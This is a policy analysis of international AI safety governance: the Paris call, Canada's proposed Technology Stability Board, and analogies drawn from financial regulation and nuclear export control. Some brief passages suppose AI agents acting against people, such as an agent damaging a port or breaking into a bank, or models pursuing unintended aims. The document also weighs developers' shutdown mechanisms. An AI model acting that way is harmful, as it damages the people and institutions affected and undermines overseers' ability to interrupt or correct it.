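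Both accounts come from people with a stake in how the story is told. Le Hénanff was explaining a failed initiative to her own parliament, and the official was anonymously defending a refusal. They agree that the United States declined, so that is fairly certain. Le Hénanff is the only source for the suggestion that the other six were ready to sign.

Ahead of the talks proposed for December, France is promoting the idea in Europe with the help of INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI, and Inria, its public research institute for computing. France can use both without anyone else's approval, but they will still need access to models that are mostly American.

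### Who signed the Paris call

Five days after the Senate hearing, Macron gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video. In a post translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), he announced, "We secured commitments from everyone on three priorities". But not all the governments at the meeting signed the joint declaration. The table compares the participants listed in *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, a report by the German agency dpa-AFX, with the signatories listed in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

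| Government | Took part on 9 November | Signed that day |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Yes | No |
| United States | Yes, through Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | No |
| Germany, Italy, European Union | Not among the listed participants | No |

The call remains open to new signatories. BetaKit confirms that neither the US nor the Chinese government had signed it. Bessent's presence shows that Washington was willing to hear the proposal, although he is responsible for finance, not technology.

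France and Canada were the only G7 members to sign. If six members were really ready for a joint statement in October, the absence of Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan needs explaining. The texts differ, and a government might accept an information-sharing group but hesitate to make new promises on legal liability. Germany and Italy may also have wanted the EU to act as a whole. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* includes a subheading on whether the initiative bypassed the EU, which sets many of the rules that Finland, France and the Netherlands have to follow.

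Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways (Libnanews, 2026). Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and repeated his plan to make AI a priority of his G20 presidency. He may not have wanted to commit to a French text a year before presenting his own.

Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Seven companies took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), and some reports give that figure as the number of signatories. Four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio represented.

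Google and Meta did not sign. Google's absence is more awkward because Hassabis had asked the G7 leaders in June for a standards body that would work with other democracies. All six developers at the Evian lunch from G7 countries other than the United States signed. The four from Britain, Germany, Italy and Japan went further than their governments.

### What the signatories promised

In May the ministers had promised discussions, whereas the Paris call says "we commit". It also says that no state, company or international organisation "can solely manage all these risks". OpenAI had called in July for a US-led forum, but it could sign this without contradicting itself because a country can lead a forum without managing all the risks alone.

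The main promises, from the text that Canada published and ABC Color's summary of the French communiqué, are these:

| Who | Promise |
|---|---|
| Governments, developers and researchers | Create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publish results that are not sensitive |
| All signatories | Improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents; study a new international mechanism for cooperation |
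| Developers | Publish their models' abilities, limits and known risks; let qualified independent experts evaluate them; set up ways to interrupt them; strengthen internal oversight |
| Governments | Clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders; open confidential channels for whistleblowers |

The common evaluation framework would rest on shared technical standards and test methods. These would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, as well as risks from models that act more independently or pursue aims their developers didn't intend. The signatories want to build on existing frameworks and on the international network of government testing bodies, so people who already do this technical work would do most of it.

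The published versions of the text differ by one word. Both list areas where the signatories want quick results. Canada's version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification". Critics found verification missing from the Hiroshima reports, and a company would have good reason to care which version it had signed.

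The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository "could" contain stress test results and red-teaming procedures. If it does, readers will be able to compare results, which the Hiroshima reports rarely provide. The passage doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive. A developer has to withhold a working method for getting round its safeguards, since publishing it would help attackers, but it could use the same exception to withhold a result that is merely embarrassing. An outside body that saw the full results could tell the two apart, but the passage doesn't provide for one.

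The signatories also promised strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This adds little where a standard is already law, because companies have to follow it anyway. The promise could matter more in the United States, where most standards for frontier models are voluntary. If an American agency recognised a test method, OpenAI and Anthropic would have publicly committed themselves to following it. But the agency could choose a lenient method, and the other signatories would have no say in the choice.

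**Interruption.** According to ABC Color, developers will set up mechanisms to interrupt their models. BetaKit describes a promise to shut systems down when things go wrong, which is stronger because a company can have an off switch without agreeing to use it. Neither outlet mentions anyone outside the company having the power to order a shutdown. An executive deciding whether to stop a model that millions of customers use would face great pressure to wait for more evidence.

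The promise is also easier for some signatories to keep than for others. OpenAI runs its leading models on computers it controls and can cut them off. Mistral and Black Forest Labs have released models that people can download and run themselves, and Hugging Face distributes such models. None of these three companies can stop a copy on somebody else's machine, so an interruption mechanism can cover only the services they host, and testing before release matters more for them.

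The signatories will study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation on incidents. Le Hénanff had wanted the high-level group to deliver roughly that mechanism, rather than a study. The whistleblower channels may produce results sooner, because each government can open its own without waiting for the others. An employee who sees a developer hide a dangerous test result would then have somewhere besides the press to report it.

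Liability is harder. If an American company's agent damages a Dutch port, a Dutch court may be able to rule against the company but struggle to collect the money. Clearer Dutch law would only partly help the port, because the Netherlands would also need the cooperation of the United States, which has not signed.

Libnanews notes that the French communiqué includes no timetable or sanctions. Without a deadline, nobody can show that a signatory is late with the repository. A company that breaks its promises risks bad publicity, much as it does under the Hiroshima framework. The promises here are more specific, however, and journalists and former employees could cite them when criticizing the company.

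### A group with the United States or a call without it

France needed American consent to create a G7 group, but it could open a declaration for signature on its own. The Paris call could also be more demanding than a joint statement, which even the most reluctant member has to accept, because governments that dislike the call can decline to sign it. The French text of November therefore covers liability, whistleblowers and ways to interrupt a model, none of which appears in the accounts of October's statement.

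The tradeoff for France was weaker authority over the companies. Only Cohere and Mistral are headquartered in countries whose governments signed. The other eight are subject first to governments that did not sign. EU law still applies to firms that sell in Europe, as it did before the call.

Suppose an OpenAI agent broke into a Finnish bank. Finland could remind OpenAI of its promise to report serious incidents, and OpenAI would be embarrassed if it had stayed silent. If the agent belonged to Google, Finland would have no such promise to cite and would have to rely on European law or ask Washington for help. A G7 group wouldn't help Finland directly, since Finland isn't a member, but the EU would have a seat and could raise the incident with American officials.

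The American government might also bring in companies that are ignoring the call. It got Google and Meta to sign the White House accord in September. France has no comparable influence over them, and adding friendly governments would not provide it, as the Hiroshima Friends Group has shown. Publication of the first test results from OpenAI or Anthropic would help the Paris call more than the support of another ten governments.

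The call has one practical advantage over the group. The American G7 presidency could leave the high-level group off the agenda in 2027, but France can keep organising meetings of the call's signatories and invite Washington to them.

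## Canada's Technology Stability Board and its models in finance

Canada signed the Paris call in November, but since September 2026 it has also been promoting its own proposal for a Technology Stability Board, which would evaluate AI models before companies release them. Prime Minister Mark Carney took the idea from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body for financial rules that he once chaired. The FSB has no legal powers, yet its members have adopted many of the same rules, sometimes a decade after first calling for them. They could do this because they already had supervisors who can give orders to banks, and agreed measures of a bank's strength. Most governments have no equivalent supervisors or agreed measures for frontier AI.

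### What Canada proposed

At Evian in June, Carney reportedly compared a future AI forum to the Financial Stability Board. In mid-September he told Bloomberg that a technology stability board along the same lines "would make sense", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports.

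The minister and the prime minister seem to have been describing different institutions. The FSB leaves bank inspections to national supervisors, helps them agree on rules, and then checks whether they have adopted them. A board built the same way would leave model testing to national AI security institutes, while a board that evaluated models itself would have to build its own testing staff. The first design is cheaper and Canada could start it sooner, but its value would depend on how good the national institutes are.

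Canada has left most of the other details open:

| Feature | What Solomon had said by 3 December |
|---|---|
| Members | No names, but he had discussed the idea with G7 and G20 counterparts |
| Parent body | Possibly the G7 or the G20 |
| Power over companies | "Global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation" |
| Starting date | "Very quickly" |

BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reports that Solomon thought the board could be created under either the G7 or the G20. The choice would matter a good deal because in 2027 the United States will chair the G7 and Britain will chair the G20, where China and Russia would also have to agree.

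It is also unclear whom Solomon has consulted. He spoke of a meeting with G20 ministers on 18 September, but a British-Canadian statement reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) calls the participants in that day's meeting "like-minded ministers", a phrase diplomats would hardly use for the whole G20.

Canada has been careful not to claim the idea as its own. Solomon told reporters in Montréal that no single country was trying to take credit. Asked a week later whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to Canadian legislation and said the government was "advocating alongside our partners", according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026). Other governments may find it easier to join a board that doesn't look Canadian. The drawback is that nobody is clearly responsible for writing the first draft.

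Canada would also have a conflict of interest. At a summit with the EU that autumn, the government announced that it was taking a financial stake in Cohere. If the board tested models before release, Canada would help judge both Cohere's models and those of its American competitors. State-owned banks create the same conflict in finance, where reviewers from other countries provide a partial check.

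### How other governments responded

The EU was the most welcoming. With Carney in the audience on 16 September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating models, verification and early warnings. She did not mention a board in the remarks CityNews quoted. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told BetaKit that Europe had begun to enforce its AI Act but that no such rules existed internationally, although "the risks are very global". A board could help the EU spread rules like its own, but the EU could also face pressure to weaken its rules so that others could join.

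In October, Britain and Canada renewed a bilateral AI security partnership, under which they will work on compatible security standards, exchange information on frontier models and explore coordinated evaluations. The Observer's text does not name the Technology Stability Board, but the work would be useful preparation for such a board, because two institutes can write a common method more easily if they have tested the same model together.

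On the day Solomon described the board, President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax and repeated his opposition to regulation at the United Nations. He was dismissing the debate as a whole rather than this proposal, but a board that might delay American releases would be hard to reconcile with what he said. The timing was also poor because Canada had pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August.

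Carney raised the subject with China when he met Xi Jinping on 17 November. The Canadian account of the meeting said the two leaders would strengthen cooperation but named no mechanism or timetable, as EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) reports. Citing the news agency AFP, EconoTimes adds that Carney proposed monitoring methods and sharing lessons from AI incidents. These proposals are far more limited than testing models before release, but rivals might accept them more readily because neither would have to show the other an unreleased model.

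On 3 December, Solomon said the need for a board had become "more urgent". An apparent attack on Canadian government systems had just affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. He would not say whether governments had confirmed the board or it was still theoretical, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). "We're working with our allies," he said.

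### How the Financial Stability Board works

The FSB began as a G7 project. In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors created the Financial Stability Forum so that finance ministries, central banks and supervisors could compare what they saw. The 2008 crisis showed that the group was too small. At its London summit in 2009, the G20 turned the forum into the FSB and brought in large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. Swissinfo's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos* (2026) confirms the date. Canada could also start with a few willing countries and expand later, but in finance that expansion took ten years and a worldwide crash.

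The Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s members include financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions and the committees that write detailed standards. It reaches about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups. The Bank for International Settlements hosts its permanent secretariat in Basel, Switzerland (FSB, 2026).

Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) look for weaknesses in the financial system. When they agree that a weakness needs a common rule, a specialist body drafts it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision drafts rules for banks, and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) drafts them for securities markets. Each government then has to write the standard into its own law or regulations. The FSB and the specialist bodies track which governments have done so and publish the results.

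Members don't have to comply with the FSB's decisions, which under its charter "shall not be binding" and create no legal rights or obligations (FSB, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review*, 2025). But they do have to undergo peer reviews, which the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes as an obligation of membership. In these reviews, officials from other countries examine how one member, or the whole membership, has handled a subject. In October 2026, for example, the FSB published a review of the emergency funding that governments keep ready for failing banks. The review found gaps, according to Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026).

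A critical review causes a government some embarrassment. It may also lead foreign supervisors to watch the country's banks more closely and lenders to charge those banks more. Members also have their own reason to comply, because a bank collapse in one country can bring down banks in another.

### From a G20 request to a national rule

The rules on margin for derivatives show the cycle working as intended. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. When two firms trade one privately, each relies on the other to pay. In 2008 the insurer AIG, which had sold enormous amounts of protection against defaults, could not raise the cash it owed when those contracts lost value. Margin is collateral that both sides hand over in advance in case one of them cannot pay.

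| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The G20 asks for margin rules |
| September 2013 | The Basel Committee and IOSCO publish the standard after two public consultations |
| October 2015 | American bank regulators adopt their version |
| September 2016 | The rules start for the largest dealers in the United States, Canada and Japan |
| February 2017 | The EU starts, five months late |
| 2019 | 16 of the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions have comprehensive rules in force |
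| September 2022 | The last and smallest group of firms comes under the rules |

According to Mondo Visione, the two standard-setters concluded in 2025 that members had put the framework into effect. They found "no evidence of material issues" and proposed no changes. A body without legal powers had helped change how firms in competing financial centres secure their contracts with one another.

The rollout took eleven years. Some of the delay was deliberate, because smaller firms needed time to build systems for exchanging collateral, and the standard-setters postponed the final phases by a year during the pandemic. AI developers release new models every few months, so a test method that took eleven years to reach all its users would cover models no longer in use.

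### Where adoption slipped

The Basel III rules on bank capital have fared worse. A capital ratio compares the money a bank's owners stand to lose with the bank's loans and other assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. The rules require a bank with €100 billion of weighted assets to have at least €4.5 billion of the strongest kind of capital, plus buffers.

Large banks may calculate some of the weights with their own models. Supervisors discovered that banks holding similar assets were reporting very different risks, and usually convenient ones. The Basel Committee therefore set a floor on how far a bank's own calculations can reduce its requirement. The floor was part of the reforms that the committee completed in December 2017, and it finished the rules on trading risks in January 2019, according to the Basel Committee (2025). Members had agreed to start in 2022 and later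 moved the date to 2023. By October 2025 the G7 countries had reached very different stages:

| G7 member | Final Basel III reforms |
|---|---|
| Canada | In force since 2023, but with further increases in the floor suspended |
| Japan | In force for large international banks since March 2024 |
| France, Germany, Italy | In force through EU law since January 2025, except for the rules on trading risks |
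| United Kingdom | Postponed to January 2027 |
| United States | Proposed in July 2023, not adopted |

American banks had campaigned hard against the 2023 proposal. When it stalled, other governments that supported the standard worried that their own banks would have to hold more capital than American competitors. Britain said in January 2025 that it was waiting for clarity about American plans, and the EU gave a similar reason for delaying the trading rules. Canada suspended the increases in its floor in February 2025. If the United States stayed out of an AI board, the board's members might likewise hold back rules that their developers regarded as a handicap.

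The FSB's own review found that members had not achieved full, timely and consistent adoption of 15 years of reforms. South Africa requested the review, and former FSB chair Randal Quarles led the group that carried it out. The reforms covered banks too big to fail, derivatives, investment funds and other non-bank lenders, Basel III and crypto-assets, as Regulation Tomorrow's *G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025) lists. In March 2026 the FSB said it would look for the causes of a slowdown (FSB, 2026).

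Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned in October 2025 that uneven adoption of global financial reforms leaves the financial system exposed to shocks (FindKnowDo, *FSB Chair Calls for Full Implementation of Global Financial Reforms*). The Bank's regulatory arm had postponed Basel III nine months earlier. Bailey (2025) announced in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that the FSB would write fewer new policies and put more effort into getting members to implement existing ones.

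### Bailey's letters on AI

Bailey (2026) also raised frontier AI with the G20 in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, which the FSB published on 31 August 2026. He warned about both the models and a possible fall in markets. His most immediate concern was cyberattacks. Banks depend on a small number of technology suppliers, so an attack on one supplier could damage confidence in many banks at once.

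He wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that he also saw a danger in fixing flaws too quickly. As AI finds more of them, banks will have to install fixes faster, and a rushed fix can itself break a payment system.

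According to Fitzgerald's *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, Bailey wrote that many jurisdictions lack procedures for managing how developers build, release and deploy frontier models, and he asked governments to make safe release a priority. This supports Carney's diagnosis, and Bailey knows the FSB's limits better than most. But he did not ask for a new board in the reported passages, and the FSB promised only to consider what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". Its mandate covers the financial system, and supervisors who can tell banks how to use a model have no power over when OpenAI releases one.

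The October letter stayed within those limits. It went to the G20 on 12 October with reports that the American presidency had requested, including sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The FSB consulted the public on a draft of the practices between June and 22 July and published the final version on 15 October. Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank led the work. So an international body can write AI guidance in months when its members want it, though this guidance has yet to be adopted.

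The final text contains twelve practices, four on governance and eight on managing risks over the life of an AI system, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Evidently in response to consultation, the FSB dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that AI agents "do not reason like humans". Although Trump was rejecting AI regulation at the time, the request came from Washington, which shows that American officials will accept international guidance on AI if it is voluntary, comes from an existing body and applies more to a model's users than to its developer.

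### The Financial Action Task Force

Finance has a second model with stronger enforcement, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). The G7 founded it at its Paris summit in 1989 to stop criminals from laundering drug money. The FATF published forty recommendations in 1990 and extended its work to terrorist financing after the attacks of September 2001. The recommendations set out what national laws should contain, such as requirements that banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments.

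The FATF checks the results through mutual evaluations. Assessors from other countries study a government's laws, visit to interview officials and bankers, and rate the country on each recommendation and on how well its system works in practice. A country that does badly gets time to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" with an action plan and deadlines. A "black list" is for the most serious cases, which in late 2025 were Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. None of this is legally binding on the listed country, but banks everywhere read the lists.

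Listing seems to change laws. The FATF named 23 jurisdictions in its first exercise, in 2000 and 2001, and all had done enough to leave the list by October 2006. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to adopt laws against terrorist financing, and she attributes much of the effect to pressure from banks and investors. Changing practice is harder. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many struggled to enforce them.

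Kida and Paetzold, in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), estimated that grey-listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. An earlier study of payment messages by Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller disruption, with listed countries receiving up to 10% fewer payments from abroad and no change in the number they sent. Neither study can fully separate the effect of listing from the effects of the problems that led to it. Grey-listing also hurts people who have not laundered money, such as families who rely on money from relatives abroad and charities whose banks close their accounts. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria so that it would list fewer of the poorest countries.

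FATF pressure is weakest on the United States, the country an AI board would most need to influence. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States a failing grade for letting people hide who owned a company. In January 2021 Congress enacted a law requiring companies to report their owners, but reporting did not become mandatory until January 2024. The FATF raised the grade that March. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. One bad grade was never enough for the FATF to list a country, and few banks could have avoided the United States anyway. The review probably helped get the law passed, but it could not prevent the exemption.

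### Testing the analogy

Carney's comparison with the FSB is most useful as a checklist of what finance already had:

| In finance | Nearest equivalent for frontier AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors who can fine, restrict or close a bank | The European Commission under the AI Act; the US Commerce Department through export controls | Similar powers in most other countries |
| Capital ratios | Computing power used in training; scores on tests of dangerous abilities | An agreed measure of whether safeguards match the danger |
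| Compulsory reports to supervisors | Hiroshima reports; voluntary testing agreements | In most countries, a duty to report and an outside check |
| The Basel Committee and IOSCO | ISO/IEC; the network of AI security institutes | A common test that governments have agreed to put into law |

A measure of risk may be the hardest element to supply. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Regulators can estimate that figure without the developer's full cooperation, but it reflects a model's scale rather than its safety, much as a bank's size doesn't show its strength. Two models trained with the same number of calculations would get the same figure even if one had excellent safeguards and the other had none. Test scores measure the danger more directly, but developers choose many of the tests themselves, much as banks once chose risk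 models that made them look safer. Under a rule like the Basel floor, a company could keep its own tests but would also have to run a standard one, and it could not claim to be much safer than the standard test showed.

Capital ratios were crude at first as well. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, treated a loan to a sound company and a loan to a shaky one as equally risky. Supervisors used it anyway and improved it over the next three decades. An AI board could likewise begin with a rough test of models' hacking ability. It would have less time to correct the test, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

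Banking and frontier AI are also distributed differently among countries. Every FSB member has banks, so each accepts limits on its own firms in return for limits on the others'. Most members of an AI board would have no frontier developer to restrain. They would mainly be asking the United States, and perhaps China, to restrain theirs, and would have little to offer in return except access to their markets.

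Canada already has some power of that kind. In April its bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a bulletin on what frontier AI means for banks, naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The bulletin relies on existing guidelines for cyber risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers, so it needed no new treaty or law. *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reports that by October the supervisor was considering minimum standards for banks in response to frontier models and autonomous agents. If supervisors in other FSB countries asked banks for the same test results, developers that wanted to sell to banks would have a commercial reason to produce them. However, the risk that worried Bailey most was an attacker using the model, who would not be a bank's customer.

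## Nuclear and missile technology: what earlier coalitions achieved

Bank supervisors have no power over a hostile government that wants to misuse a model. Governments faced a similar problem with nuclear and missile technology, and three times the United States used its technical lead to propose common rules. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under a world authority, but the Soviet Union refused. It had more success with two looser groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Both still exist and limit what their members export, though they did not require their founders to give up any weapons.

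### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. He proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security and would license and inspect the rest. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

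The Authority would have surveyed the world's uranium and thorium and taken control of them. It would have run the plants that make bomb material, spread those plants around the world, and had the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries with a licence from the Authority could still have operated research reactors and produced some nuclear power.

Baruch thought this arrangement would make cheating easy to spot. An inspector who visits a national plant has to work out whether its purpose is peaceful. If only the Authority could lawfully run such a plant, the inspector would just have to find one run by anyone else.

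In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge, but only once an adequate system of control was working and punishments for violators were in place. Baruch gave no date for this. Governments would first agree on a charter, and the Authority would then take control in stages. Before then, the United States would release enough information for others to understand the plan, and more once they had ratified the treaty.

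He also wanted to suspend the five great powers' veto in the UN Security Council, so that none of them could protect a country that broke the rules. He argued that punishment had to be quick because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. The emphasis on immediate punishment was a late change. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American government study on which the plan drew, had relied on openness and cooperation instead, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains.

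The Soviet Union would not surrender its veto, and it complained that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. It had good reason to be wary, because it would have had to open its mines and plants to an international body while the United States still had a nuclear arsenal. Without a veto, it could also expect to lose most votes. The commission adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by a vote of 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, New York Herald Tribune, 1946, in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*).

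The American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the first risk. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American government saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe while its own conventional forces were rapidly shrinking, so it refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls.

A fairer timetable might not have saved the plan. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the United States no longer had a monopoly to trade.

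Still, ten governments in the commission voted for the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who studied the years 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. But the ten governments could not put the plan into effect without the Soviet Union.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The UN commission closed in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) describes it as a much weaker body that relied on "partial measures". The IAEA doesn't own or run national nuclear plants. It exercises control mainly through safeguards, a system of records and inspections for checking whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

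The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 greatly extended these checks. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals. Many more governments could accept the treaty than the Baruch Plan, because no country had to hand over its nuclear industry.

However, inspectors can miss what a government hides. Iraq belonged to the treaty and still ran a secret weapons programme, and outsiders learned its full extent only around the time of the Gulf War. The IAEA, which Altman cited as a precedent for AI in July 2026, can inspect and report but cannot take over a plant.

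### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold it, and the United States had supplied heavy water for India's nuclear programme. Both exporters had believed the programme was civilian. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

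The NPT required safeguards on nuclear equipment but did little to stop the sale of sensitive know-how, such as how to enrich uranium. France, a major exporter, had also refused to sign the treaty, so if the other exporters turned down a customer, France could make the sale.

Kissinger's advisers gave him a choice between a large public conference and a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear countries, and he chose the quiet meeting. He wanted other governments to share the work because, as he told his staff, a new nuclear power would threaten "fifty other countries" before it threatened the United States. He expected Washington to end up "in a leading position" anyway. He also approached the Soviet Union at the start, even though it was the main American rival, because it could become a large exporter.

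France was the hardest to persuade. Its diplomats did not want to join a group that poorer countries would see as a "cartel", or to come under pressure from the other members. West Germany would take part only if France did. In April 1975 Kissinger promised the French that the group would decide by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts they had already signed, and that meetings would be confidential. A week later Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London.

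These promises limited what the guidelines could require. Canada wanted exporters to demand safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, not just on the goods they sold. The Americans had wanted much the same, but France objected and Kissinger would not risk losing French participation. The guidelines that the seven completed in November 1975 therefore covered only the exports themselves. A buyer had to protect the material from theft, accept IAEA safeguards on items from an agreed "trigger list", and promise not to make nuclear explosives. Suppliers would also show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs.

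The guidelines closed many loopholes but left others. They couldn't stop a country from developing a bomb with its own technology, and the trigger list omitted dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. In 1978 and 1979, British officials discovered that A. Q. Khan's network had been trying to buy inverters, electrical devices it needed to run centrifuges for Pakistan's enrichment programme.

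Seven more countries joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1976, including Poland and East Germany. But the members could not agree on full safeguards, and the group stopped meeting in 1978. It resumed in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. In 1992 it added a dual-use list and made full safeguards a condition of most nuclear exports to countries that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states. Canada had wanted that condition 17 years earlier. The group now has 48 participating governments, including China, which joined in 2004.

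Each government writes the group's guidelines into its own law and decides on its own export licences. The group itself cannot approve or refuse exports. Governments notify one another when they refuse a dual-use sale, and the others agree to consult before approving a similar one. An exporter that turns down a customer can therefore be fairly confident that a competitor won't take the order.

### An exception for India

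India had never signed the NPT and kept part of its nuclear industry closed to inspectors, so the 1992 rule shut it out of most nuclear trade. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh of India agreed to end that isolation. The Bush administration then spent three years trying to get the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the rule.

Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the objections. They wanted trade to stop if India tested another bomb and a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded an exception without such conditions. Condoleezza Rice, then US secretary of state, lobbied governments by phone. The Nuclear Suppliers Group approved the exception by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). One diplomat said many had felt "pressured to some extent into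 a decision by the Americans", according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*.

India made some concessions, repeating its pledge to refrain from testing and agreeing to give the IAEA more authority to investigate its civilian nuclear activities. According to Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008), the exception allowed members to sell India trigger list items only for civilian facilities under safeguards. Supporters could argue that more of India's nuclear industry would now be open to inspection.

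But India's military nuclear facilities stayed closed to inspectors, and the text had no provision ending nuclear trade after another test. If a member thought India had broken its commitments, the group would meet, but any single government could block a joint decision to cut off supplies. American law did require the United States to end its own nuclear trade with India after a test, unless the president intervened.

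The Nuclear Suppliers Group says its guidelines are not discriminatory, since members must give the same assurances as everyone else when they import nuclear goods. This is a fair answer to the charge that members favour themselves, but it does not explain why India got an exception and Pakistan, which had also stayed outside the NPT and tested bombs, did not. The group was created in response to an Indian nuclear test, but later exempted India after a long campaign by the United States, its most powerful member.

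The group later narrowed India's exception by banning sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT. The Indian government protested that its partners must "fully honour their commitments", The Hindu reports.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The G7 countries made their own attempt in the 1980s. In November 1982 President Ronald Reagan signed a directive to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The directive tightened American export controls, told officials to seek cooperation from other suppliers, and allowed exemptions for certain friends and allies, according to Nonpro Archive's *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (2023).

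American officials talked to Britain first, and the other five G7 members soon joined. By March 1985 the seven had a common position and had agreed to apply the controls before announcing them. According to Ozga's *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (1994), France held up the announcement because it wanted American concessions over a treaty to make the South Pacific a nuclear-free zone. The seven announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

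The American role was larger than the joint announcement suggested. Ozga notes that the new restrictions were "virtually identical" to existing American ones, so the United States had in effect persuaded six allies to adopt its own rules. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995) is a first-hand account of the talks from inside the Pentagon. In its foreword, the former State Department official Vann Van Diepen credits expert staff, who did much of the work themselves with the backing of senior officials. He expects future arms control to rely more on non-binding "coalition-of-the-willing" arrangements like this one than on treaties. He also warns that Speier's account reflects a dislike of the State Department.

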